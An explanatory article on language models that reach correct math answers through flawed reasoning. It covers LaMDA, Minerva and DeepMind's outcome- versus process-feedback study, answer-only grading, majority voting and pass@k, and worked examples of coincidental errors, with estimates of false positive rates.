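# Right answers reached through wrong reasoning in mathematical language models

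## How language models of 2021 and 2022 solved mathematics problems and how they were graded

A language model can give the correct answer to a mathematics problem while the reasoning it writes down is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) includes an example from LaMDA, a Google model. In the problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, one-third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. LaMDA worked out that 12 penguins swim and 12 go into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer. This is correct only because 36 − 12 − 12 also equals 12, and LaMDA never did that subtraction. If a quarter of the penguins had gone to each place, the same steps would have given 9 instead of the correct answer, 18.

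A false positive is a solution whose final answer (the number, expression or option at the end) is correct, but whose reasoning trace (all the steps the model writes before it, also called a chain of thought) is wrong or incomplete. Three research groups reported false positives in 2022. Their findings bear on how far a benchmark score overstates what a model can do, and on whether a reader can rely on the written steps as well as the answer.

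### Writing a solution one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single digit. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then a program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it yields one solution per problem. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each run yields a different solution. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. The program doesn't go back and erase tokens under either method. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course rarely recovered.

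A model asked to answer immediately also has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to compute the answer, however hard the problem. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed a way around this limit that kept the same architecture. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then 86. The model can use each written result in the next step, and a longer problem gets more tokens and therefore more computation.

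The scratchpad produced large gains on some tasks. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger. The scratchpad also raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7% in a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on that task.

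In January 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which produced similar behaviour without extra training. They put eight worked examples before the problem, each with its steps written out in ordinary sentences, and the model continued in the same style. On a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not benefit. The smallest LaMDA model's accuracy fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, and Wei and colleagues described the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical.

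Wei and colleagues also tested what the gain depended on, using the largest LaMDA model, which scored 6.5% without worked steps and 14.3% with them. When the examples replaced the steps with a row of dots, which uses tokens but carries no content, the score was 6.4%. When the examples gave the answer before the steps, it was 6.1%. The gain therefore required steps that had content and came before the answer. This is some evidence that the model used the steps, but it does not show that the steps were right. Wei and colleagues listed the lack of any guarantee of correct reasoning among the method's limitations. Scratchpads also lack this guarantee. According to a later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), they preserve intermediate results but do not check the move from one to the next.

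### Two benchmarks

Most work on mathematics in these years used two collections of problems. One was GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, all written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. The answer is six. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Each comes with a solution in plain language, and every final answer is an integer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to give the answer without any steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

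MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and described them in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and a full written solution with the final answer in a box. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose (seven). Six university students tried 20 problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

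Language models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Writing out a solution before answering lowered their accuracy, though Cobbe and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40% on MATH, which they called impractical.

### What the graders checked

On both benchmarks, a program compared only the model's final answer with a reference answer. For GSM8K, an exact match between two strings of digits is enough. MATH answers are harder to compare because one value can be written in several forms, so Hendrycks and colleagues wrote formatting rules that treat, for instance, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper on Google's Minerva model, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used SymPy,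 a symbolic algebra program that can determine that 1/√3 equals √3/3. They marked a solution correct if its final answer matched, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

Researchers had no automatic way to check the reasoning. Comparing a model's solution with the reference solution does not work, because a correct solution can take a different route, and Minerva's often did. In one case, Minerva found a particle's speed by differentiating its position, while the reference solution divided the length of a circle by the time taken to go round it. A program would have had to judge whether each sentence of mixed English and algebra followed from the ones before. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used human raters in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and said they kept to a single dataset because of the cost of recruiting them. Because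 answers had to be checkable, Lewkowycz and colleagues left out every problem that asked for a proof when they assembled a new set of undergraduate science problems.

Majority voting samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised PaLM's GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 sampled solutions per problem. Their explanation was that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. A model that is right only 30% of the time can therefore still produce the correct answer by majority vote, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The guide frames its argument in terms of correct reasoning chains, but majority voting counts only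 final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as much as one that reasons soundly.

Pass@k is more generous. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled solutions has the correct final answer. The measure comes from programming, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a problem as solved if any of *k* programs passed a set of tests. To get a steadier estimate they drew a larger number of samples, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and for each problem computed

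$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples drawn from the *n* include no correct one.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 18, and five samples end in 20, 20, 18, 26 and 9. Majority voting picks 20 and fails. Pass@5 counts the problem as solved because one of the five samples ends in 18. Six of the ten possible pairs of samples miss the 18, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If the solution ending in 18 got there by a mistake, pass@5 would still count the problem as solved, but majority voting would still pick 20. Lewkowycz and colleagues mainly reported single-sample accuracy and majority voting, partly because, they said, pass@k is more exposed to such false positives.

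### The three papers of 2022

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), which used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, to test whether a model could improve by training on its own reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. In June, Lewkowycz and colleagues presented Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and tested how well it could solve technical problems without a calculator or other tools. In November, Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to test whether it is better to train a model on the correctness of its final answers or on the steps that lead to them.

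The largest Minerva model reached 50.3% on MATH with majority voting, under grading that ignored whether the reasoning was sound. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had thought 40% was out of practical reach.

### What researchers already knew

Right answers for wrong reasons were a known problem in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a small program that a computer can run. Writing correct programs as training data takes experts, so researchers often trained systems on the programs' results instead, but a wrong program can return the right result. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, called such programs "spurious" and studied them in a setting where they are very common. Their system read a statement about a picture of coloured shapes, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall",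 and had to produce a program that returned true or false, so even a random program had an even chance of being right about any one picture. A program that checked only for something yellow would be right about every picture in which the statement holds.

Goldman and colleagues used a dataset that pairs each statement with four pictures. They rewarded a program only if it was right about all four, which cuts the chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. Without this rule, accuracy on their development set fell from 85.7% to 58.2%, little better than always answering "true". Ordinary accuracy also counts lucky answers as correct, and fewer of these pass when a system is tested on all four pictures. On the public test set, their best system judged 84.0% of individual cases correctly but was right about all four pictures for only 65.0% of the statements.

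The problem persisted. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, called it the predominant challenge in training parsers from results alone, and Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) were still proposing new filters in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*. Uesato and colleagues, who cited the 2017 work, thought mathematics might be less prone to it because a wrong step in a calculation seldom leads to the right number.

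In the GSM8K paper on word problems, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a second model that scores solutions and that later papers call a reward model. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. They warned that some solutions would reach the correct answer through "flawed reasoning, leading to false positives", so the verifier was trained on some bad solutions labelled as correct. Using the verifier still improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Picking the highest-scoring solution worked better as the number of candidates rose to 400, but then began to work worse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the wider search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

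Wei and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand in 50 random GSM8K solutions from LaMDA that had correct final answers. In the main text, they report that two of the 50 reached the answer by coincidence, but in an appendix they report only one, the penguin problem. Two is probably correct, because the caption above the printed examples gives a total of seven imperfect traces, which matches two coincidental answers plus the five solutions with minor flaws listed in the appendix. The acknowledgements also mention a correction to the error analysis.

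The rate is low either way, but it depends on what counts as minor. In one of the five, guests at a lunch leave 14 of 40 pieces of pie, and the problem asks how many they took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 and that 26 were left, then answered 26. Another solution contains the equation 60 − 1/3 = 40. A stricter reader would fail both. The sample is also small, and two lucky answers in 50 solutions are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%.

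Wei and colleagues attributed the low count to the format, since a free-response answer is hard to reach by accident. They wrote that wrong reasoning was much more likely to lead to the right answer on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The difficulty of the problems may also matter. LaMDA solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven, so the 50 solutions probably came from the easier problems in an already easy benchmark.

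## How a wrong derivation can end in the right answer

LaMDA got the penguin problem right by coincidence. Lewkowycz et al. and Uesato et al. printed other solutions in full, so a reader can find the line where each one goes wrong. Some of these are also coincidences. In others, the model used a false rule that works for the problem at hand, gave an answer that does not follow from its steps, or made a wrong statement alongside correct arithmetic. Changing the numbers in the problem and repeating the same steps often helps to tell these cases apart.

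Lewkowycz and colleagues took the Minerva examples from problems where majority voting failed and only one of 256 solutions sampled from the 62-billion-parameter version had the correct final answer. They expected false positives to be most common in this group, so the examples are good for studying mechanisms but are not typical of Minerva's work.

### Coincidence

One MATH problem is to count the integers in the list 25, 26, …, 250 that are not perfect cubes. The list has 250 − 25 + 1 = 226 numbers, and four of them are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222.

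Minerva also subtracted 4 from 226, but it got the 4 by an invalid method. It wrote that the first cube in the list is 25³ = 15,625 and the last is 250³ = 15,625,000, although neither number is in the list. It gave their base-10 logarithms as 4 and 7 (they are about 4.19 and 7.19) and calculated the number of cubes between the two numbers as 7 − 4 + 1 = 4. Subtracting logarithms does not count cubes, and there are in fact 226 cubes from 25³ to 250³, one for each integer from 25 to 250. A correct count at this step would therefore have led Minerva to the answer 226 − 226 = 0.

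The same method gives 4 for any list that runs from a number to ten times that number, because the cube of the last number is 1,000 times the cube of the first, so its logarithm is exactly 3 higher. But the list from 30 to 300 contains only three cubes, so Minerva's steps would give 267 instead of the correct 268.

Two mistakes can also cancel each other out. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that had correct final answers but contained a step that a human rater had marked wrong. The model that wrote them had been trained only on whether its final answers were correct. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The total is 65, so he misses his target by 55. The model added the sales incorrectly and got 55, which it subtracted from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from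 120, which gave the correct answer of 55.

Subtracting a number from 120, and then subtracting the result from 120, gives back the original number, so the model's final answer is the same as its wrong total. That total matches the correct answer because the model's error of ten turned 65 into 55, and those two numbers add up to the target of 120. If Sam had sold 70 crates and the model had again lost ten, it would have answered 60 instead of 50.

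Sometimes an error is too small to change the answer. Another MATH problem shows rows of numbers (one 1, two 2s, three 3s and so on, with 15 numbers in the first five rows) and asks for the 30th number. The next two rows should have six 6s and seven 7s, so the 8s start at position 29 and the answer is 8. Minerva wrote five 6s and six 7s, which made the 8s start at position 27, but the 30th number was still 8. Minerva's list is wrong at only three of the 15 positions from the 16th to the 30th, so its answer would have been right for any of the other 12.

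To test whether Minerva had memorized the benchmark, Lewkowycz and colleagues took twenty problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved by majority vote, altered the wording or the numbers, and sampled new solutions. Accuracy on the altered problems tracked accuracy on the originals and was not clearly lower. It should have dropped if the model's wrong methods had produced right answers only because of the particular numbers in the original problems. This is reassuring only about the problems they chose, because such coincidences should be rare among answers that win a majority vote and more common among answers that only a few samples reach.

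### A false rule that works for the problem

The arcsine of a number is the angle whose sine is that number. One MATH problem asks for the value of

$$\sin(\arcsin 0.4+\arcsin 0.5)\cdot\sin(\arcsin 0.5-\arcsin 0.4).$$

The reference solution expands both factors to get the identity sin(*x* + *y*) · sin(*x* − *y*) = sin²*x* − sin²*y*. With *x* = arcsin 0.5 and *y* = arcsin 0.4, the product is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

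Minerva's solution was one line long. It replaced the sum of the two arcsines with the arcsine of the sum, did the same for the difference, and got

$$\sin(\arcsin 0.9)\cdot\sin(\arcsin 0.1)=0.9\cdot 0.1=0.09.$$

Arcsines do not add this way. The angles arcsin 0.4 and arcsin 0.5 add up to about 53.6 degrees, while arcsin 0.9 is about 64.2 degrees. The true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112, so Minerva's first factor is too large and its second is too small. The two errors cancel exactly because, for numbers *a* and *b*, the false rule gives (*b* + *a*)(*b* − *a*) = *b*² − *a*², which is the correct value.

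The rule gives the right product for every *a* and *b*, so changing the numbers does not expose this mistake. The product is correct even when one of the steps is impossible. With 0.6 and 0.8, Minerva's method requires the arcsine of 1.4, which is not a real number, but 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 is still the right answer. Asking for the first factor alone would expose the mistake, since with 0.4 and 0.5 the rule gives 0.9 and the correct value is about 0.805.

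Lewkowycz and colleagues classified this solution as correct reasoning with too little explanation, not as a false positive. They said such solutions would lose some points in proper grading. Their view is defensible because every expression in Minerva's line equals 0.09, so every equation is true. A program that compared the two sides of each equation would find no error. But Minerva gave no reason for the first equality, and its next expression, which puts 4/10 + 5/10 inside a single arcsine, suggests that it used the false rule, so a strict grader would call the solution a false positive.

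### An answer that does not follow from the steps

In another problem, Arnold waters his cactus plants every 9 days and feeds them every 60 days. He did both last Tuesday. The task is to find the day of the week when he will next do both. The least common multiple of 9 and 60 is 180. Since 180 days is 25 weeks and 5 days, the answer is Sunday.

Minerva gave the least common multiple as 90, which is not a multiple of 60. It subtracted 7 to get 83 days, then placed the day 12 days after the next Tuesday and answered Sunday. The output does not show where the 12 came from. Counting either 90 days from last Tuesday or 83 days from the next one leads to a Monday. Sunday is still the right answer because 12 and 180, the correct number of days, both leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

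The 12 may come from the number of weeks in 83 days, which is just under 12. If Minerva rounded this up and then treated the weeks as days, it reached the right answer by luck, with odds of roughly one in seven. Minerva may instead have already been likely to answer Sunday and produced a number that fitted. The text is not enough to tell whether either explanation is right. In 2025 researchers named unexplained leaps to a correct result "miracle steps".

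The gap is easier to see in one of the five solutions from Uesato and colleagues. Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away, so she has 80 feet to go and the boat will take on 16 litres. The model correctly found the 80 feet and wrote the product 80 × 0.2, but it entered 80 × 0.02 into its calculator and got 1.6. It repeated in the next line that the boat had taken in 1.6 litres, yet gave the correct final answer of 16.

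No step in the solution leads from 1.6 to 16. The model may have gone back to the product it wrote first, which equals 16. Or it may have learned that final answers in GSM8K are always integers, which would rule out 1.6. In either case, the last written result did not determine the answer.

One Minerva solution could belong here or among the coincidences. Two positive numbers have an arithmetic mean of 2,700 and a harmonic mean of 75, and the task is to find their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Minerva correctly found that the product is 2,700 × 75, whose square root is 450. To simplify the root, it replaced 2,700 with 30 × 30, which is 900, and 75 with 5 × 15, then gave the root as 30 × 15 = 450. The square root of 900 × 75 is about 260. Minerva dropped a factor of 3 under the root when it replaced 2,700 with 900, and restored it by treating the square root of 75 as 15,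 which is the square root of 225.

Lewkowycz and colleagues could not tell whether, in such cases, two mistakes had cancelled or the model had ignored a mistake and relied on the correct parts. If the model ignored the mistake, the line containing it played no part in producing the answer, and the trace is not a faithful account of how the model got there.

### Wrong statements around correct arithmetic

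Some solutions contain false statements even though all their calculations are right. Uesato and colleagues singled out an especially bad example from the same model that had learned only from final answers. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, then 6 by 2 to get 12. But it introduced the second multiplication by writing that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

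A reader who knows what the wrong sentence should have said can correct it, and the calculation would also work with other numbers. A pupil trying to learn the method from the derivation would have more trouble. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that training on final answers does not reward a model for writing steps that make sense to a person.

The model's solution to the jellyfish problem contains a smaller slip. One-fifth of the jellyfish in a tank are large, and one-third of the large ones change colour under ultraviolet light. The task is to find how many jellyfish are in the tank if six change colour. The model correctly worked out that 1/15 of all the jellyfish change colour, so the total is 6 ÷ (1/15) = 90. But it wrote 15/(1/15) = 90, where the left side equals 225. It had written the 6 correctly earlier in the same sentence, so it probably put 15 in its place by mistake. A calculator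 would have exposed the error, but the model could choose when to use one and did not do so here.

The jellyfish solution appears among ten randomly chosen solutions from one of Uesato and colleagues' best models, labeled only as having a correct final answer. Minerva made a similar mistake on a Polish school exam, in a solution that Lewkowycz and colleagues included among their positive examples. The problem was to square 2√8 − 3√2. Since 2√8 = 4√2, the answer is (√2)² = 2. Minerva wrote 2√8 as 2√2 · 2√2, which is 8, but then continued with 4√2, as if it had written 2 · 2√2.

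In a longer case, a class has 30 boys, three times as many girls as boys, and one-tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model divided 30 by 10 and called the result 3 boys. It repeated over several lines that there were 3 boys. Then, without correcting itself, it multiplied 3 by 30 to get 90 girls and added 90, 30 and 3 to get 123, the right answer. The last two lines are a sound solution on their own, but they contradict most of the earlier lines.

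Raters are most likely to disagree about solutions like these. Uesato and colleagues asked their raters to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that gives incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Of the five random examples, one failed because of a blank line before the answer, and the researchers said they would have passed it. In another, the marked step is a calculator entry that gives the price of a ten-cent cookie as 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.1.

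Two raters judging the same solution with a correct final answer agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was correct. Most of these traces were good, so two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.34. On the training problems, which included many solutions with wrong final answers, kappa was 0.915 for locating the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues explained that a solution with a wrong answer often has one fairly clear mistake, while errors in a solution with a correct answer can be more subtle.

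### How many false positives to expect

A simple model can predict when false positives will be common. Suppose a share *p* of a language model's solutions are sound, and that every sound solution ends in the correct answer. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, are flawed, and each flawed solution reaches the correct answer with probability *g*. The share of all solutions that are false positives is then (1 − *p*)*g*, and the share with correct final answers is *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*. Dividing one by the other gives

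$$\text{expected false positive rate}=\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p+(1-p)\,g}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 solutions in three cases.

| Case | *p* | *g* | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions with correct answers | Expected false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard problems, free answer | 0.3 | 0.02 | 300 | 14 | 4.5% |
| Very hard problems, free answer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50 | 19 | 27.5% |
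| Moderately hard problems, five options | 0.3 | 0.2 | 300 | 140 | 32% |

Flawed solutions are no more likely to reach the correct answer on the very hard problems. The number that do rises only from 14 to 19, because there are more flawed solutions. The false positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that come from flawed solutions, rises mainly because there are far fewer sound solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that Minerva's false positive rate did rise with difficulty. On multiple-choice questions, the number of sound solutions stays the same, but a flawed solution that picks one of five options at random is right a fifth of the time. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues expected.

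Goldman and colleagues' four-picture rule lowers *g*, the chance that a spurious program passes, from about 1/2 to about 1/16. If 30% of programs were sound, the rule would cut the share of spurious programs among those that pass from 54% to 13%.

Benchmarks report accuracy, which includes the lucky answers, and not *p*. If *A* is the accuracy, the same rate can be written as

$$\frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

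This makes it possible to estimate *g* from a hand count. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K was 14.3%, and Wei and colleagues found two coincidental answers among 50 correct ones, which implies a *g* of about 0.7%. If the five solutions with minor flaws also count as wrong, *g* rises to about 2.3%. The value of 0.02 in the table is therefore reasonable for word problems with free-form answers, although 50 solutions are too few to estimate it precisely. Even a small *g* produces a high false positive rate if sound solutions are rare enough.

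An overall rate can hide differences between easier and harder problems. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have *p* = 0.55 and half have *p* = 0.05, with *g* = 0.02 throughout. The average *p* is 0.3, and the false positive rate for the whole benchmark is 4.5%, as in the first row of the table. The rate is 1.6% among the easier problems and 27.5% among the harder ones.

The formula uses a single value for *g*, but in the examples it varies with the kind of mistake. A wrong count of cubes will rarely give the right total, while a slip like the one in the jellyfish problem hardly ever changes the answer. Suppose 1% of flawed solutions contain only a harmless slip and always reach the right answer, and the other 99% reach it 1% of the time. The average *g* is then about 0.02, and about half of all false positives come from the harmless slips. Two graders who disagreed only about whether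 such slips count as errors would report false positive rates that differed by a factor of about two.

*g* can also change with problem difficulty. If hard problems have more unusual answers, a flawed solution is less likely to reach them. With *p* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.002, the expected rate is only 3.7%, lower than for the moderately hard problems in the table. The prediction that harder problems have more false positives therefore holds only if *g* does not fall too fast as *p* falls. On multiple-choice questions, exam writers often base the wrong options on common mistakes, which would lower *g* below one in five. And if a model can reach an answer without relying on the steps it writes, *g* can be high for reasons other than luck.

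The formula also describes single solutions, but drawing many samples makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly (*p* = 0), but each sample has a 2% chance of reaching the correct answer anyway (*g* = 0.02). If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 256 is correct is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, and the problem then counts as solved under pass@256. If *g* is only one in a thousand, the chance is still 23%.

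## How often Minerva was right for the wrong reasons

Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions by hand twice. In a cross-section of solutions with correct final answers, 8% were false positives. For problems that Minerva almost never got right, the rate was between 24% and 56%, depending on which flaws count.

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens. Text-cleaning programs often strip out formulas, but the team kept them so that the model could learn standard notation, as Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model.

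Both hand checks used the version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters. PaLM at that size solved 4.4% of MATH before the extra training. Minerva solved 27.6% with greedy decoding and 43.4% with majority voting over 256 samples. Its pass@256 was 84.5%, so at least one sample had the correct answer for nearly three-quarters of the problems it failed by majority vote.

### Solutions from every difficulty level

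For the first check, Lewkowycz and colleagues took Minerva's greedy-decoded solutions to 100 random MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level. The counts and intervals in the table are inferred from their published rates.

| Level | Published false positive rate | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| 3 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
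| 4 | 15% | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| 5 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |

The exact rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if the researchers checked 20 correct answers per level. "Under 5%" would then mean that none of the 20 had wrong reasoning. If this is right, the researchers drew their problems from those that Minerva had answered correctly. A sample from the whole benchmark would have given them only about 30 correct solutions, with very few at level 5.

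With so few solutions per level, the difference between levels 2 and 3 is not meaningful, and the 30% for level 5 is only a rough figure. The rise with difficulty is more reliable. The implied counts are 2 false positives in 60 solutions at levels 1 to 3 and 9 in 40 at levels 4 and 5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The simple average of the five rates is between 11% and 13%, depending on whether "under 5%" counts as 0% or 5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported 8% because they weighted each level by how often Minerva got it right. If *a* is the accuracy at a level and *f* is the false positive rate there, the weighted average is

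$$\frac{a_1f_1+a_2f_2+a_3f_3+a_4f_4+a_5f_5}{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5}.$$

This is the right average for estimating how many of Minerva's correct answers are false positives, because hard problems contribute few correct answers. Suppose Minerva's accuracy was 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at the five levels. Level 5 would then supply one in sixteen of the correct answers, and its 30% false-positive rate would add less than two percentage points to the average. The average would be 6.3% counting "under 5%" as zero and 9.1% counting it as just under 5%. Dyer and Gur-Ari gave the rate as "less than 8%", which suggests the team used the higher value.

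If the 8% of Minerva's correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning are excluded, its benchmark score falls only slightly, from 27.6% to 25.4%. The formula for expected false positives implies that about 3% of Minerva's flawed solutions reached the right answer, slightly more than the estimates for LaMDA on word problems. The problem is more common on hard questions, where the best estimate is that three in ten correct answers rest on bad reasoning.

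On the Polish school exam, Minerva got 19 of 26 multiple-choice questions right. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote that valid reasoning supported the "prevailing majority" of the 19 correct answers but gave no count.

### Problems with one correct sample in 256

About 2,000 problems that Minerva had failed by majority vote counted as solved under pass@256. In 270 of them, exactly one sample had the correct final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 of these samples and sorted them into five categories.

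Eleven solutions (44%) were correct. The researchers judged the reasoning in four (16%) to be correct, although these applied formulas without explaining them. Four (16%) used a wrong method, such as counting cubes with logarithms, and four (16%) used the right method but made a minor mistake. The remaining two (8%) were false positives on problems that depend on a diagram, which MATH supplies as drawing code.

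One problem has a diagram of a right angle, and the task is to find the rest of the full turn, which is 360 − 90 = 270 degrees. Minerva found the 270 but called it "the angle of the sector" and then added the angle of a triangle that is not in the diagram. It calculated this second angle as 180 − 90 − 90 = 0, so its answer was still 270.

The wrong methods, minor mistakes and diagram problems account for 10 of the 25 solutions, or 40%. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the false positive rate at "roughly 30%" and did not explain the difference. They may have left out the two diagram problems, which would make the rate 8 in 25, or 32%.

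They then estimated how many problems Minerva had really solved at pass@256. Majority voting accounts for 43% of the benchmark, and they assumed that 8% of these answers were false positives, as in the first check. Pass@256 adds another 41%, for which they assumed a rate of 30%. The share of problems with a sound solution is then

$$0.43\times 0.92+0.41\times 0.7\approx 0.68.$$

The paper's main text puts the corrected figure above 68%, but the appendix gives 65% for the same calculation. A false positive rate of 40% would give 65% with the unrounded scores, so the appendix figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

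The 68% is a cautious estimate. The 30% comes from problems with a single correct sample, but most of the 2,000 problems had several correct samples, and only one needs sound reasoning for the problem to count as solved. The same applies to the problems that Minerva got right by majority vote. The estimate's weak point is its small sample, since 10 false positives in 25 solutions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 59%.

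The false-positive rate depends as much on how the solutions are labelled as on the sample size. Four solutions were labelled as correct but unexplained. Counting one of them, the solution to the arcsine problem, as a false positive raises the rate from 40% to 44%. Counting all four would raise it to 56% and lower the corrected pass@256 to 58%. Forgiving minor mistakes and missing explanations would give a rate of 24% and a corrected pass@256 of 71%.

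Lewkowycz and colleagues labelled the solutions themselves. They also sorted Minerva's wrong answers by type of mistake, and noted that some of those categories depended on human judgement. The low agreement between DeepMind's raters on solutions with correct answers suggests that another team could easily have sorted the same 25 solutions differently.

### Why pass@k lets in more false positives than majority voting

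A lucky solution has to appear only once to count under pass@k, but its answer has to be the most common one to win a majority vote.

Lewkowycz and colleagues worked out how common an answer must be before a vote over *k* samples can reliably find it. Suppose the model gives the answer with probability *p*. The answer's share of *k* samples then varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). They required *p* to be more than two standard errors above zero, which simplifies to

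$$p>\frac{1}{k/4+1}.$$

The threshold is about 6% for 64 samples and 1.5% for 256, and an answer above it still has to appear more often than any other answer. Pass@k has no threshold, so even a correct answer that the model gives 0.4% of the time will probably count at 256 samples.

This is also why majority voting and pass@k respond differently to more sampling. On MATH, majority voting had reached 97% of its final accuracy at 64 samples, because by then the most common answer was usually clear. Pass@k kept rising as rarer answers appeared. When Lewkowycz and colleagues accepted any of the five most common answers, the 62-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.4% to 64.9%, about halfway to its pass@256. As a measure counts rarer answers, a larger share of its gains comes from problems that the model rarely solves with sound reasoning.

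Voting makes lucky answers less likely to win, but it does not remove false positives. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem whose answer is 18. Twelve are sound, and eight others reach 18 through faulty reasoning. Fifteen give the answer 20, and no other answer appears more than ten times. The answer 18 wins with 20 votes, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved. But a reader who is shown one of those 20 solutions at random has a 40% chance of getting a false positive. Without the eight faulty solutions, 18 would have had only twelve votes and lost to the wrong answer, which had fifteen.

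Voting offers even less protection against a false rule that always gives the right answer, such as the one in the arcsine problem. A model that has learned the rule can use it in every sample, so that all the samples agree on the right answer.

Lewkowycz and colleagues applied an 8% false positive rate to majority voting, but they had measured it on greedy solutions. Under exact string matching, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 26.5% with greedy decoding and 21.8% with single samples at the temperature used for voting. If its flawed solutions were equally likely to reach the right answer by chance in both cases, the false positive rate among sampled solutions would be closer to 11%.

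Another option is to keep pass@k but count only solutions with sound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports this measure, called Verified Pass@1024, on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Training that scored the whole solution raised the score from 26.7% to 62.6%. The drawback is that a person or program must judge the reasoning in every solution counted.

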